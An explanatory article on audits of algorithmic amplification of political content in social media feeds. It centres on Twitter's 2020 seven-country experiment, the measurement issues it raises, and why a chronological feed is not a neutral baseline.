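# Audits of algorithmic amplification across political groups on social media feeds

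## How a social feed ranks posts and what an amplification audit measures

An audit of algorithmic amplification measures whether the software that arranges a social media feed gives some posts more exposure than a simpler arrangement would. In political audits, researchers compare parties, politicians or news outlets of the left and the right. When Jack Dorsey ran Twitter, many Republican and conservative users felt that the platform restricted their reach. More recently, critics have accused Elon Musk of raising the reach of his own posts and of accounts close to his views, according to *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, a January 2026 comment from the German media research institute Leibniz-HBI. Users cannot settle these disputes by looking at their own feeds, because the platform builds a different feed for each user.

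Much of the evidence concerns Twitter, which in 2016 introduced a ranked timeline in place of one that ran from newest to oldest. Elon Musk bought the company in 2022 and renamed it X in 2023. Measurements from 2020 and 2026 therefore concern different software under different owners, even where both systems are called "Twitter's algorithm".

### From publication to the screen

Suppose a member of parliament posts a comment on a budget vote. Each time a user opens the app, the platform assembles a feed for that user, and the comment has to pass several stages to appear in it.

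The first is candidate selection, which picks a shortlist of posts because scoring every post for every user would take far too much computing. In 2023 Twitter said it received roughly 500 million posts a day and shortlisted about 1,500 for each request. On average, half of the resulting feed was in-network posts, which come from accounts the user follows, and half was out-of-network posts, which come from everyone else. The software estimated how likely each of the politician's followers was to interact with the politician, and a higher estimate put more of the politician's posts on that follower's shortlist. Someone who didn't follow the politician could be shown the comment because people they followed had reacted to it, or because it was popular in a cluster of users with similar tastes.

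The current system keeps the two sources. According to X (2026), it finds out-of-network posts by converting the user's history and each post into lists of numbers and picking the posts whose numbers best match the user's. Filters then drop posts that are too old, already seen, or from accounts the user has blocked or muted.

Next comes scoring. A model trained on past behaviour estimates, for each candidate, the probability that this particular user will take each of a range of actions. X lists fifteen, among them liking, replying, reposting, dwelling on the post, blocking its author and reporting it. The score is a weighted sum:

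score = w₁ × P(like) + w₂ × P(reply) + w₃ × P(repost) + …

Blocking, muting and reporting carry negative weights. Ordering posts this way is called engagement-based ranking, and most large platforms use some version of it. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, explains in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* that the model relies on how similar users reacted to similar posts. Users count as similar mostly because they have reacted to the same things before.

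The weights can matter as much as the probabilities. Using a file that Twitter published, Messing (2023) reported in *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?* that a like counted as half a repost, a reply as 27 reposts, and a reply that the post's author then answered as 75. In an invented example, a politician's comment has a 10% chance of a like, 2% of a repost and 0.5% of a reply, so it scores 0.05 + 0.02 + 0.135 = 0.205. A rival's insult has a 4% chance of a like, 1% of a repost and 2% of a reply, so it scores 0.02 + 0.01 + 0.54 = 0.57. The insult ranks higher, though fewer people would like or repost it. This can happen even if no engineer holds a political view. Platforms change their weights often, so Twitter's weights here describe one moment in 2023.

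Hand-written rules then adjust the scores. In 2023 Twitter multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by two to four. In *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan warned against reading this as two to four times the reach, because a score affects reach only through a long chain of user reactions. X now says it has removed "every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics", but its own description still includes rules that lower the scores of repeated posts by the same author and adjust those of out-of-network posts, as well as a final check that removes spam and gore.

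The app then displays the result, and a post's position strongly affects whether users see it. Instagram reported that in 2016 its users saw only 30% of the posts in their feeds, so a post near the bottom was unlikely to be seen. Researchers also have to decide what counts as seeing a post. Twitter's software logged a view when at least half of a post's area stayed on the screen for half a second.

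Finally, the user reacts to the post or scrolls past it, and that response becomes training data. If the user follows the politician after reading the comment, all the politician's later posts also become in-network candidates. Lum and Lazovich, in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, trace these feedback loops through account suggestions, search and moderation as well, and conclude that "the algorithm" is the whole system. The ranking therefore depends partly on whom users follow, what they click and what they reply to.

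The same loop limits what anyone can learn from source code, because the model learns from records of past engagement which posts to put first. Twitter released much of its code in 2023, and PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026) reported that X published the code of its newer system in January 2026. Without the engagement records and the production model, a reader of the code can see how the parts of the system fit together but can't tell which party gains from it, so auditors measure the system's output.

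Facebook ranks posts in a similar way. According to the June 2026 version of Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system*, the system gathers posts from friends, followed Pages and joined groups, then uses a lightweight model to narrow them to about 500. It scores those posts and mixes the types so that several videos do not appear in a row. A separate system, described in Meta's *Facebook Feed Recommendations AI system*, supplies posts from accounts the user is not connected to.

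### The chronological feed

A chronological feed shows only posts from accounts the user follows, newest first, plus, on Twitter, whatever those accounts repost. An algorithmic feed, such as X's "For You" tab, changes both the order and the pool of posts. For example, it may include a post by a politician the user doesn't follow because someone the user follows liked it, while the chronological feed will include that post only if a followed account reposts it. A difference between the two feeds can therefore come from the order or the pool, as *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) notes for X.

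A tab's label no longer reliably indicates how its posts are ordered. In January 2023 Twitter offered "For You" and "Following" tabs, and for a time "Following" showed the newest posts first. In November 2025 X began using its AI model Grok to rank that tab too. NDTV's *Elon Musk Launches 'Following' Feed On X* reported that users could still switch to chronological order, but PiunikaWeb's *X Following feed not in chronological order* (2026) reported that its writer could not find the option on an Android phone in February 2026.

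### Reach and amplification

Reach is the number of distinct users who saw at least one post from a given set, so someone who sees ten posts by a party counts once. Amplification is the extra exposure the set gets in the algorithmic feed compared with a baseline feed, usually the chronological one, which some researchers don't consider neutral.

Suppose a party's posts reach 10% of users on the chronological feed and 15% on the algorithmic feed. Reach is 1.5 times as high on the algorithmic feed, so amplification is 50%. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár, Hardt and colleagues, 2021), Twitter's own study, uses this scale. On it, 0% means equal reach, 100% means double, and a negative figure means the algorithmic feed shows the posts to fewer people. Some studies would report the same change as a rise of five percentage points, which sounds much smaller.

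A second party's posts might reach 20% of users on the chronological feed and 24% on the algorithmic one. Its amplification is only 20%, but its posts reach more people than the first party's on both feeds, so a party can have high amplification and still have low visibility. Both parties gain from ranking in this example, so a complaint of favouritism has to be about the difference between their gains.

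Auditors can compute the figure for all of a party's posts together (group amplification) or for each politician separately (individual amplification). The two results can differ in direction because politicians in the same party have overlapping audiences, and auditors count each person only once when measuring reach.

Other choices also affect an audit's result. *Making Amplification Measurable* (Stray, Thorburn and Bengani, 2023) recommends counting impressions, meaning every time someone sees a post, so ten posts seen by one person count as ten. It also recommends that auditors state which content they count, which baseline they use and what period the result covers, and that they separate the effect of the software from that of its users. The period matters because users in some experiments took three to six months to adapt to a new ranking system, and politicians and publishers adapt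 too, so a measurement from the first weeks may not hold a year later.

### Exposure, feeds and opinions

People arguing about feeds often conflate three questions: whose posts gain exposure, what a given user sees, and whether anyone's opinions change. An answer to one is weak evidence about the others.

Amplification figures for parties measure exposure but don't identify the additional viewers. A party's reach could grow because its supporters see more of its posts, or because its opponents keep arguing with it.

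Researchers have to look at whole feeds to learn what a given user sees. *Lower Quantity, Higher Quality* (2024) randomly restricted Twitter/X participants to either the algorithmic or the chronological timeline and recorded what loaded in their browsers. The algorithmic timeline carried less news, but that news was less extreme, slightly more reliable and less in line with the user's own politics. A feed can improve in these ways and still give one party more reach than another.

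Measuring a feed's effect on opinions requires surveying people before and after their feed changes. The same study surveyed its participants about the platform and found that changing their timeline had little impact on their overall perceptions, though it did change their behaviour. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, measured the content of feeds, the accounts people followed and their political views as three separate outcomes. Political views need to be divided further, because attitudes to a current issue may shift while affective polarization, the gap between a person's warmth towards their own party and towards the other one, does not change.

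### Putting political labels on posts

Auditors must decide which posts count as left or right before they can compare the two. Party membership is the clearest label. Huszár and colleagues used public records to match 3,634 accounts to legislators in seven countries, and used a survey of experts to place most parties from left to right. This method leaves out most political posts, since legislators write only a small portion of those on a platform.

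For news, auditors often use media bias ratings. AllSides and Ad Fontes Media, two American rating organisations, place outlets on a scale from left to right, and a post takes the label of the outlet it links to. Huszár and colleagues found that the two largely agreed on right-leaning outlets, but that Ad Fontes tended to rate left-leaning ones as more neutral than AllSides did. Labelling by link can also mislead, because a post that mocks a Fox News article counts as Fox News content.

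A third method is to infer an account's leaning from its followers. If most of them also follow Republican politicians, the account probably leans Republican. This works for accounts that no rater has assessed, but it measures the audience's leaning, so it may misclassify a neutral reporter with partisan readers. On Facebook, Nyhan and colleagues, in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (2023), also labelled sources by their estimated political leaning, because judging so many kinds of content one by one was too difficult.

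Language models have since made it practical to label individual posts. Gauthier and colleagues did so with language-processing software and had people check the results. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) asked the users who had received the posts to judge them, then asked the language model GPT-4 the same questions. The two sets of labels led to broadly the same findings, which is somewhat reassuring because readers may misjudge a post due to their own politics and models also make errors.

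### Why random assignment matters

People who use a ranked feed differ in other ways from people who do not, so comparing the two groups does not isolate the feed's effect. Among the participants whom Gauthier and colleagues recruited in 2023, 24% were already using the chronological feed. They were older than the rest, more likely to have a college education (63% against 56%), and used X more often. If their politics had also differed, the comparison could not have shown whether the feed was the cause.

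Randomly assigning users to feeds removes this problem because it makes the two groups alike on average, even in traits the researchers never thought to record. A later difference larger than chance would produce then comes from the feed. The control group consists of the users assigned to the comparison feed, whether they were already on it or were moved to it. The method is limited on social networks because people in the control group still see posts that users of the ranked feed have shared.

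Experiments on opinion usually report effects in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how spread out the answers are. If people rate a party from 0 to 100 and the SD of their ratings is 20 points, an effect of 0.1 SD is two points. If the ratings follow a bell curve, that would move a person from the middle of the group to about the 54th percentile. Using SDs lets researchers compare effects measured on different scales, such as a shift in views on Ukraine and a shift in time spent on the app.

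### The main audit designs

A platform can experiment on its own users, as Twitter did when it kept a random 1% of accounts on the chronological feed starting in 2016. It can also open such an experiment to academics, as Meta did on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election.

Outside researchers have several ways to audit a feed without the company's cooperation. In a paired-feed comparison, they record a user's algorithmic and chronological feeds at the same time. Milli and colleagues did this for 806 Twitter users, taking ten posts from each feed. Other audits replace human users with test accounts. *Neutral bots probe political bias on social media* (2021) gave automated accounts different first accounts to follow and tracked how their feeds changed. In newer versions, an AI agent does the browsing. Researchers can also pay real people to stay on a randomly assigned feed, as in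 the 2023 experiment on X. Some auditors use public information, such as view counts and published code, or documents that regulators demand.

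## Twitter's internal experiment in seven countries

Twitter had kept 1% of accounts on the chronological feed since 2016 as a benchmark for improving its software. In 2020, a team inside the company used these accounts as a control group to study political amplification. Huszár and colleagues found that ranking widened the reach of the mainstream right more than that of the mainstream left in six of seven countries, but they found no such difference between individual politicians on the two sides. Both results are correct, and much of the later confusion about the study comes from people repeating only one of them.

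### The two groups of users

Alongside the control group, Twitter randomly selected another 4% of accounts as the ranked group, which got the same algorithmic feed as everyone outside the experiment. Twitter assigned existing accounts at the start and new accounts at sign-up, and the assignments were permanent. By 5 June 2020 the control group contained 11,617,373 accounts and the ranked group 46,470,596. Many of these were dormant accounts or bots, and only about 7 million of the 58 million logged in on a given day. That was still enough to measure the audience of a little-known backbencher, which would be very difficult with a panel of a few thousand volunteers. Long-standing users also had four years to get used to their feed and adjust whom they followed.

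Neither group's experience of Twitter was purely ranked or purely chronological. Ranked users could switch their phones to "latest Tweets first", although the app returned to ranking after a period of inactivity, and the researchers still counted these users as ranked. Control users still received personalised search results, notifications, emails and suggestions of accounts to follow. The suggestions matter most because a chronological feed shows posts from followed accounts, so Twitter's software had some influence on what the control group saw. This is one reason to doubt that such a feed is a neutral baseline.

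### The amplification ratio

The study relied on Twitter's rule for logging views, which counted a post only if it stayed on screen for at least half a second. This excluded posts that the app had loaded but the user had flicked past. Half a second is barely enough time to read anything, but Twitter had built the rule into its app, so the team could not try a stricter one. They counted only views on the home timeline and, for legislators, only views from the legislator's own country.

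For any set of posts, such as everything a party's legislators wrote, they then calculated for each day:

amplification = ((R + 1) / (4C + 1) − 1) × 100%

R is the number of users in the ranked group who saw at least one of the posts that day, and C is the same count for the control group. Multiplying C by four adjusts for the ranked group being four times as large. The added ones prevent division by zero on days when nobody in the control group saw any of the posts. If 6,000 ranked users and 1,000 control users saw a party's posts, amplification is 6,001/4,001 − 1, or about 50%. The team averaged the daily figures over the study period.

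The formula compares all the accounts in each group, including those whose owners did not open the app. If ranking makes people open Twitter more often, every party's reach goes up, even if the software never moves a politician's post up the page. This may explain some of the boost that all parties received. It would produce a gap between parties only if ranking brought one side's audience back more often than the other's.

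### The legislators

Huszár and colleagues included a country if it had at least 100,000 accounts in the control group and if they could find reliable records of its legislators' accounts. The United States, Japan, the United Kingdom, France, Spain, Canada and Germany met both conditions. Sweden, Denmark and the Netherlands had good records but too few users, while India, Brazil, Mexico, Saudi Arabia and Indonesia had enough users but lacked reliable records. The team dropped Turkey after finding accounts for only 110 of its 600 legislators. The seven included countries are all rich democracies, so the results are a poor guide to India or Brazil.

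If a legislator had both an official and a personal account, the 3,634 accounts included both. The team used posts from these accounts between 1 April and 15 August 2020, including replies and reposts with a comment added. They left out plain reposts because several legislators may repost the same thing, which makes it unclear who should get the credit. The sample included the British and Canadian prime ministers, who sit in parliament, but not Donald Trump, then the US president, because he was not a legislator.

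In every country except France, the team compared the largest mainstream party of the left with the largest of the right. France's biggest parliamentary group was President Macron's centrist party, so there they compared the Socialists with the Republicans, both in opposition.

### What ranking did for the parties

Every party reached more people on the algorithmic feed than on the chronological one, and some had amplification above 200%, which means they reached more than three times as many people. The right was amplified more than the left in every country except Germany, where the difference between the Social Democrats and the Christian Democrats was too small to distinguish from chance.

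Canada and the United Kingdom had the widest gaps between left and right. Compared with the chronological feed, ranking increased the reach of the Canadian Liberals by 43% and the Conservatives by 167%. In the United Kingdom, the increases were 112% for Labour and 176% for the Conservatives.

To check that these gaps did not depend on a few accounts or a few unusual days, the researchers used bootstrapping, repeatedly drawing random samples of each party's politicians and of the days in the period and recalculating the result each time. They also adjusted for having made seven comparisons, since each additional comparison raises the chance that at least one will appear significant by luck.

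Party leaders have enormous followings, which could have skewed the results, so the team removed leading members of the cabinet and shadow cabinet in Britain and Canada, including Boris Johnson, Keir Starmer and Justin Trudeau. The results changed little. Being in government did not explain the pattern either, because the Conservatives governed Britain and were in opposition in Canada, yet were amplified more in both countries.

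Ranking did not favour parties at the political extremes either, although many people had supposed it did. It generally amplified Vox in Spain, the AfD and Die Linke in Germany, and the National Rally and La France Insoumise in France less than the moderate parties in those countries. This is decent evidence about how ranking treats parties but weak evidence about how it treats extremism, because elected legislators write little of the extreme material on a platform and may be more careful than anonymous accounts. A party also has less room to gain from ranking if its supporters already see its posts in chronological order.

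### Why individual politicians showed no party link

The study also reported amplification for individual politicians in the United States, Britain and Canada. Some legislators reached as many as 400% more people on the algorithmic feed than on the chronological one, while others reached fewer.

The researchers then tested whether a randomly chosen politician from one party was more likely to have higher amplification than a randomly chosen politician from the other. They used a permutation test, which shuffles the party labels many times and checks how often the shuffled labels produce a gap as large as the real one. This happened often enough that the researchers found no significant link between a politician's party and their amplification.

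This seems to contradict the result for parties. Huszár and colleagues explain it by overlapping audiences. In a hypothetical example, two parties have two politicians each, and 100 users see the chronological feed while another 100 see the algorithmic feed. Ranking doubles each politician's reach, from 10 users to 20.

| Party and feed | Reach of each politician | Users who see both | Party's reach |
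|---|---|---|---|
| Party A, chronological | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Party A, algorithmic | 20 | 0 | 40 |
| Party B, chronological | 10 | 0 | 20 |
| Party B, algorithmic | 20 | 20 | 20 |

A party's reach counts each user once, even if more than one of its politicians reaches that user. In a hypothetical example, Parties A and B have two politicians each, and every politician reaches 10 users on the chronological feed and 20 on the algorithmic feed, so individual amplification is 100% for all of them. Party A's politicians share the same 10 followers on the chronological feed but have separate audiences on the algorithmic feed, so the party's reach grows from 10 users to 40 and its group amplification is 300%. Party B's politicians have separate audiences on the chronological feed but reach the same 20 people on the algorithmic feed, so the party's reach stays at 20 users and its group amplification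 is 0%.

Party B has arguably lost nothing, since the same number of people see it and each now sees two of its politicians instead of one. If every viewer sees one post per politician, both parties' views rise from 20 to 40, so an audit that counted views, as Stray, Thorburn and Bengani recommend, would find them equally amplified. The size of the gap between left and right in the Twitter study may therefore depend on counting people rather than views.

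The two measures can differ even when politicians' audiences don't overlap, because the individual comparison gives every politician equal weight, while a party's combined reach depends mostly on its biggest accounts. Suppose two parties each have one popular politician and one little-known one, with no viewers in common. In the first party, the popular politician's reach doubles from 30 to 60 and the other's stays at 1, so the party's combined reach grows 97%, from 31 to 61. In the second, the popular politician's reach stays at 30 and the other's doubles from 1 to 2, so combined reach grows 3%, from 31 to 32. The individual comparison shows no difference between the parties, because each has one politician who gained 100% and one who gained 0%.

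The study does not report how much of the real gap came from overlap and how much from large accounts. Removing the party leaders in Britain and Canada makes it less likely that a few very prominent politicians produced the whole gap, but many other well-known politicians remained.

The evidence suggests that ranking widened the combined audience of right-wing parties more than that of left-wing ones. It doesn't show that an individual Conservative MP can expect a bigger boost than a Labour MP. Nor does it show that the two can expect the same boost, because a test can miss a real difference when politicians vary this much, and the researchers say that independence is hard to establish in small groups.

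### American news under two sets of labels

To look beyond legislators' posts, the team ran a second analysis on links to news articles that anyone in the United States might see. It covered about 100 million posts linking to 6.3 million articles from outlets that AllSides had rated, and about 89 million posts linking to 5.1 million articles from outlets that Ad Fontes had rated. The researchers excluded recipes, sport and the like. Where they could, they treated a newspaper's opinion pages as a separate outlet, because raters often place them further from the centre than the news pages. At The Wall Street Journal they could not, since its web addresses look the same for both. (The published paper is inconsistent about when they collected the posts. Its main text gives 1 April to 15 August 2020 and its methods section 1 March to 30 June.)

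With the AllSides labels, amplification was 16% for news outlets on the right, 12% for those on the left, and lower still for those in the centre. The gap between right and left was four percentage points, compared with 124 between the two main Canadian parties. The right was also amplified more among legislators, but the gap for news outlets is so much smaller that it adds only a little support to that finding.

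Amplification also varied more among outlets within a category than between categories. AllSides (2021) reported that Breitbart, well to the right, had 12% amplification, the same as the left-wing category as a whole, while the New York Post had 24%. On the left, Vox had 16% and BuzzFeed had −2%.

The results were different with the Ad Fontes labels. Amplification of the left category was 10.5%, clearly below the rest. The other categories differed little, except that neutral outlets were amplified significantly less than the others. The feeds were the same, but the categories contained different outlets. AllSides counts Vox, BuzzFeed and CNN's opinion pages as left, while Ad Fontes puts them one step closer to the centre, so its left category contains outlets such as Slate, the Daily Beast and the Intercept. AllSides places the New York Post, which had high amplification of 24%, on the right,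 while Ad Fontes rates it neutral.

AllSides argued that its ratings yield only a slight advantage for the right because Ad Fontes treats many left-leaning outlets as neutral. AllSides has an interest in the comparison, but the lists of outlets support its point about the labels. Huszár and colleagues declined to say which set of ratings was better. Judging by these two sets, an estimate of how much Twitter's ranking favoured right-wing news depends partly on how outlets such as The New York Times are classified. AllSides rates the paper's news pages as left-leaning, while Ad Fontes rates them as neutral.

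### Is the true effect larger?

Control users still see what ranked users share. If ranking puts an MP's post at the top of a ranked user's feed and that user reposts it, the MP's reach rises in both groups, and comparing the groups misses the increase they share. Huszár and colleagues say this problem, which statisticians call interference, prevents their experiment from giving an unbiased estimate of the effect of ranking, and that their figures "likely underestimate" it.

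Suppose 10% of users would see a party's posts if Twitter had no ranking at all, but with ranking, 20% of ranked users see them and, because of reposts, so do 12% of control users. The experiment would measure amplification of 67%, although ranking had doubled the party's reach among ranked users. Ranked users who switched to "latest Tweets first" would shrink the measured difference further.

But this holds only if ranking increases how much of the party's content the control group sees. Ranking might instead reduce it, because ranked users see popular posts by strangers and might repost those in place of posts by their MP. If that cut the control group's figure from 10% to 8%, the experiment would show 150%, although the true effect would still be 100%. The researchers present their view as an intuition and offer no estimate, but an increase does seem more likely, since a post that more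 people see will usually get more reposts.

A bigger problem is that the study may overestimate the gap between parties even if it underestimates the boost for each. Say ranking doubles the reach of both the left and the right, from 10% to 20%, but left-wing users repost more, so the control group's figure rises to 14% for the left and 11% for the right. The experiment would then show boosts of 43% for the left and 82% for the right, and the entire gap would come from reposting. If right-wing users reposted more, the experiment would understate a real advantage for the right. The study doesn't measure this effect. Its inference is reasonable for the general boost to politicians but unproven for the difference between left and right, which is what people argue about.

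A further difficulty is that politicians and their staff had tuned their posting to the ranked feed, as Eckles (2021) pointed out in *Algorithmic transparency and assessing effects of algorithmic ranking*, a written statement to a US Senate subcommittee. If everyone had a chronological feed, they would post differently, perhaps more often or at other times of day. Eckles, who studies cause and effect in networks at MIT and disclosed working as a consultant to Twitter, "would not be surprised" if key results disappeared or reversed once researchers allowed for such responses. This prediction has no data behind it, but his argument does show that "the true effect" can refer to a world nobody has observed, in which Twitter never introduced ranking and everyone acted accordingly.

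The experiment is much stronger on the narrower question of how a user's exposure changes when Twitter puts that user on a chronological feed and leaves nearly everyone else on a ranked one. Both groups used the same platform, where the same politicians were posting and about 99% of accounts had the ranked feed, so reposts by users with ranked feeds were part of the conditions both groups faced. For this question, the comparison needs no correction for interference, and the finding that ranking helped right-wing parties more holds.

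Huszár and colleagues also note that Twitter's own use of the experiment limits their findings. The company had used differences between the two groups to improve its ranking. It did not train its models on the control group's data, but it routinely checked their predictions against that data before deciding whether to launch a feature. The algorithmic feed therefore kept changing, partly in response to the experiment measuring it. The percentages apply to the ranking in mid-2020, during the first months of the pandemic and a US presidential campaign, and the study can't show whether the right had the same advantage in 2017.

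### What Twitter said it knew

All six researchers worked for Twitter or had a paid consulting role there, and nobody outside the company had access to the raw data. They gave an unusually full account of how the company handled the project. They chose their hypotheses in late 2019, before testing them, and recorded them in an unpublished document. These first hypotheses were about abuse, polarization and misinformation. In June 2020 the team prioritized political content because better outside data existed for it.

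Colleagues at Twitter improved the study in two ways. The public policy team objected to covering only the United States and Britain, which led to the wider list of countries. Others distrusted relying on a single set of media ratings, so the researchers bought a second. The policy, investor relations, legal and communications departments all had to approve the paper, and the researchers report that none asked for changes. But Twitter could have blocked publication, and readers have only the researchers' account of what happened before it.

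Twitter released the findings on 21 October 2021, two months before the journal version. The company said it knew that its ranking amplified some political content more, but not why. It called amplification a problem only if the preferential treatment comes from how the company built the algorithm rather than from how people interact with it. It added that "all algorithms amplify" and promised further analysis of the causes.

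That test is hard to apply because the advantage can come from both the design and the users, as it would if the software gives replies a high weight and right-wing politicians get more replies. In an interview for Platformer's *How Twitter got research right*, Rumman Chowdhury, who led the company's machine learning ethics team, and Jutta Williams, the team's product lead, were confident that the effect was real but could only guess at its origin. Their guesses included the weights in the software and right-wing politicians' habit of writing posts that draw comments. The Washington Post's *Twitter Amplifies Conservative Politicians. Is it Because Users Mock Them?* (2021) suggested that the comments were often hostile.

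Twitter had also specified that the right's advantage appeared "when studied as a group", a phrase that Newsweek's *Twitter worker who pointed out right wing bias on platform fired* quoted a year later. Most headlines left out this qualification. Milmo (2021), in *Twitter admits bias in algorithm for rightwing politicians and news outlets*, wrote in the Guardian that the company had admitted amplifying "more tweets" from the right, but Twitter had reported a difference in how many people saw each side's posts and had left open whether it amounted to bias. Thalen's headline, *Twitter admits its algorithm favors right-wing content but doesn’t know why*, did keep the uncertainty about the cause.

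The worst distortion was to tie the finding to the alt-right, as Heah (2021) did in *Twitter Admits Its Platform Boosts Alt-Right Content But Doesn’t Know Why*, although far-right parties were generally amplified less than moderate ones.

Later accounts have tended to omit the result for individual politicians. According to Jacobin's *Why Is X Showing Me Ben Shapiro Posts?* (2024), Twitter's engineers had concluded that the algorithm "systematically favored conservative parties". The article correctly refers to parties, but "favored" suggests a cause, which the engineers said they had not found. *Liberals and conservatives share information differently on social media*, a 2025 paper on how members of the US Congress post, cites the study as showing that Republican members "were amplified more than Democratic" ones. That is true of the two parties' combined reach, but the study did not find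 a link between individual members' party and their amplification, though it tested for one.

### The promised data and the end of the team

Twitter offered aggregated data to any researcher who asked and accepted its terms, which prohibited passing the data on. The files included amplification figures for each party, daily audiences for 150 news outlets and the list of legislators' accounts, but not amplification figures for individual legislators. Outside researchers could reproduce the comparison between parties, but they could not check the finding of no link between party and individual legislators' amplification, or determine whether overlapping audiences or a few large accounts had produced the gap between parties.

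Twitter's *Investing in privacy enhancing tech to advance transparency in ML*, published in 2022, acknowledged that the data it had shared limited other researchers' ability to replicate the findings of its amplification study. It announced a partnership with OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds software for analysing data without seeing it. A researcher sends a calculation to the company's servers and gets back only the result, with safeguards against identifying any user. OpenMined's *Announcing our partnership with Twitter to advance algorithmic transparency* named the amplification study as an inspiration. The partners planned to repeat the study first on synthetic data, artificial records made to resemble the real ones, and Twitter hoped to open the real data after that.

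Elon Musk took over the company in late October 2022. Chowdhury's team had expected the takeover and rushed to publish its remaining papers in the weeks before, according to Syme's *Twitter's team focused on ethics rushed to publish research papers*, which was based on former employees' interviews with Wired. In early November the company dismissed Chowdhury and others on the team. Gizmodo found about half a dozen members who had announced their departure, one of whom suggested that the whole team was gone. Former employees said the team had been working on "important new research on political bias", according to Fortune (2023). That may have been the analysis of causes that Twitter had promised a year earlier, though this is not stated in the reports.

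The replication on real data apparently never took place. Outsiders could not rebuild the study from public posts because Twitter never published who had seen them, and the posts themselves disappear over time. *Nonrandom tweet mortality and data access restrictions* reports that deletions and the platform's tighter data rules now considerably affect attempts to repeat Twitter research, especially on sensitive subjects. OpenMined's software did eventually let independent researchers audit recommendation systems at LinkedIn and the video platform Dailymotion, as the organization describes in *New Research Shows Promise for Safe, Secure & Private Auditing*.

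## Why a chronological feed is not a neutral baseline

Twitter measured amplification against the chronological feed, and *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (June 2026) still used that baseline to audit X. Some researchers call the chronological feed neutral. *Can Few Lines of Code Change Society?* (2023), for example, compares three versions of engagement-based ranking with it as the "neutral" recommender. Kristian Lum and Tomo Lazovich, both former Twitter researchers, argued against this view in a 2023 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute.

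A platform influences even its chronological feed, because users find many of the accounts they follow through its ranked feed, search results and account suggestions. If any of these favoured a party in the past, the party now has more followers than it otherwise would, and its posts take up more of the chronological feed. An auditor who divides the party's exposure on the algorithmic feed by its exposure on the chronological one will miss this past favouritism, because it raises both figures.

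### Two equally appealing parties

Suppose parties A and B would each get half of all views on a platform that had never favoured either. But account suggestions have favoured A for years, so A now gets 60% of views on the chronological feed. If the ranked feed also gives A 60%, measured amplification is 0% for both parties, even though A gets 20% more views than it would under an equal split and B gets 20% fewer.

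The table shows what the auditor would measure if today's ranking gave A a smaller share.

| A's share of views under today's ranking | Measured amplification of A | Measured amplification of B | A's views compared with an equal split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0% | 0% | +20% |
| 55% | −8% | +13% | +10% |
| 50% | −17% | +25% | 0% |

At 55%, ranking still favours A but appears to suppress it. At 50%, ranking treats the parties equally but appears to favour B. Similarly, some of the advantage Twitter measured for right-wing parties in 2020 could have come from ranking that undid an earlier tilt towards the left. Nobody has shown that such a tilt existed in the six countries, but the amplification figures can't rule it out.

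### The simulation

Lum and Lazovich built a small artificial platform with 100 accounts to show how this happens. In each round, every account posts a number drawn at random from a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The number represents the account's interests at that moment, and users find a post more relevant the closer it is to their own number. All the accounts draw from the same curve, so none is more appealing than another in the long run.

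The platform then favours a few accounts, chosen arbitrarily. For each user i, it gives the post of every other account j a score:

score = |vᵢ − vⱼ| − b × Iⱼ

Here vᵢ and vⱼ are the two accounts' numbers, b is the size of the boost, and Iⱼ is 1 if account j is favoured and 0 otherwise. The platform shows each user a fixed number of posts, starting with the lowest scores. When b = 0, it shows the most relevant posts. Two random accounts are about 1.13 apart on average, so a boost of 1 cancels most of that distance.

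After each round, users have a 5% chance of following each account they were shown. Over 50 rounds, a user has a 23% chance of following an account that appears in one round in ten and a 92% chance of following one that appears in every round, so the boost gradually gives the favoured accounts more followers. Lum and Lazovich then run five more rounds and divide the favoured accounts' appearances in ranked feeds by their appearances in chronological ones. A result of 1 means equal exposure, or 0% on the scale Twitter used.

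In one version of the simulation, the boost is 1 during the 50 rounds of history and then changes. When the new boost is small, the result is below 1, so accounts that the platform is still helping appear to be suppressed. For example, suppose 20 of the 100 accounts are favoured, so their fair share of views is 20%. Their accumulated followers give them 50% of views on the chronological feed, while today's weaker boost gives them 35% on the ranked one. The auditor divides 35 by 50 and gets 0.7, even though these accounts have 1.75 times their fair share. Even a very large new boost produces a result barely above 1, and the larger the boost, the more the measurement understates it.

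In another version, the boost stays the same throughout. The measured result is then about 1 for any size of boost, because the followers reflect the same bias as the ranking. With an unbiased history, the largest boosts would have produced a result of about 4.

Lum and Lazovich acknowledge that real people choose whom to follow and differ in their interests. They made the accounts identical to have a fair share to compare with, which no auditor of a real platform has. Their rules also exaggerate the problem in one way, because the simulated users find accounts only through the biased feed and never unfollow anyone, while real users also follow friends, colleagues and politicians they know from television. The simulation shows that the error can occur and even reverse the sign of a result, but it gives little indication of how large the error is on Twitter or Facebook.

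### How platforms have shaped whom people follow

There is good evidence that account suggestions can have a large effect on follower counts, including those of politicians. In 2009 Twitter had a list of about 500 suggested accounts, picked by a handful of employees, and new users automatically followed 20 of them, chosen at random, unless they declined. According to the Associated Press' *Twitter user list favors Dems in Calif. gov race* (2009), the list favoured the Democrats in California's race for governor. Democrats Gavin Newsom and Jerry Brown had 1.2 million and 960,000 followers, although Brown had posted less than any other contender. The three Republicans were not on the list, and each had fewer than 5,000 followers.

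Twitter added the Republicans to the list within three weeks of that report. *Twitter to overhaul user list seen as partisan* (Thompson, 2009) reports that Meg Whitman went from 4,160 followers to nearly 61,000, Tom Campbell from 1,660 to 57,500 and Steve Poizner from nearly 2,600 to 56,500. All three gained between about 54,000 and 57,000 followers, which suggests that the growth came from the list and owed little to their own appeal. Even without ranking, a chronological feed would have carried each candidate's posts to a much larger audience after the listing than before. The list did include nationally known Republicans such as John McCain, so the California case doesn't establish a general tilt.

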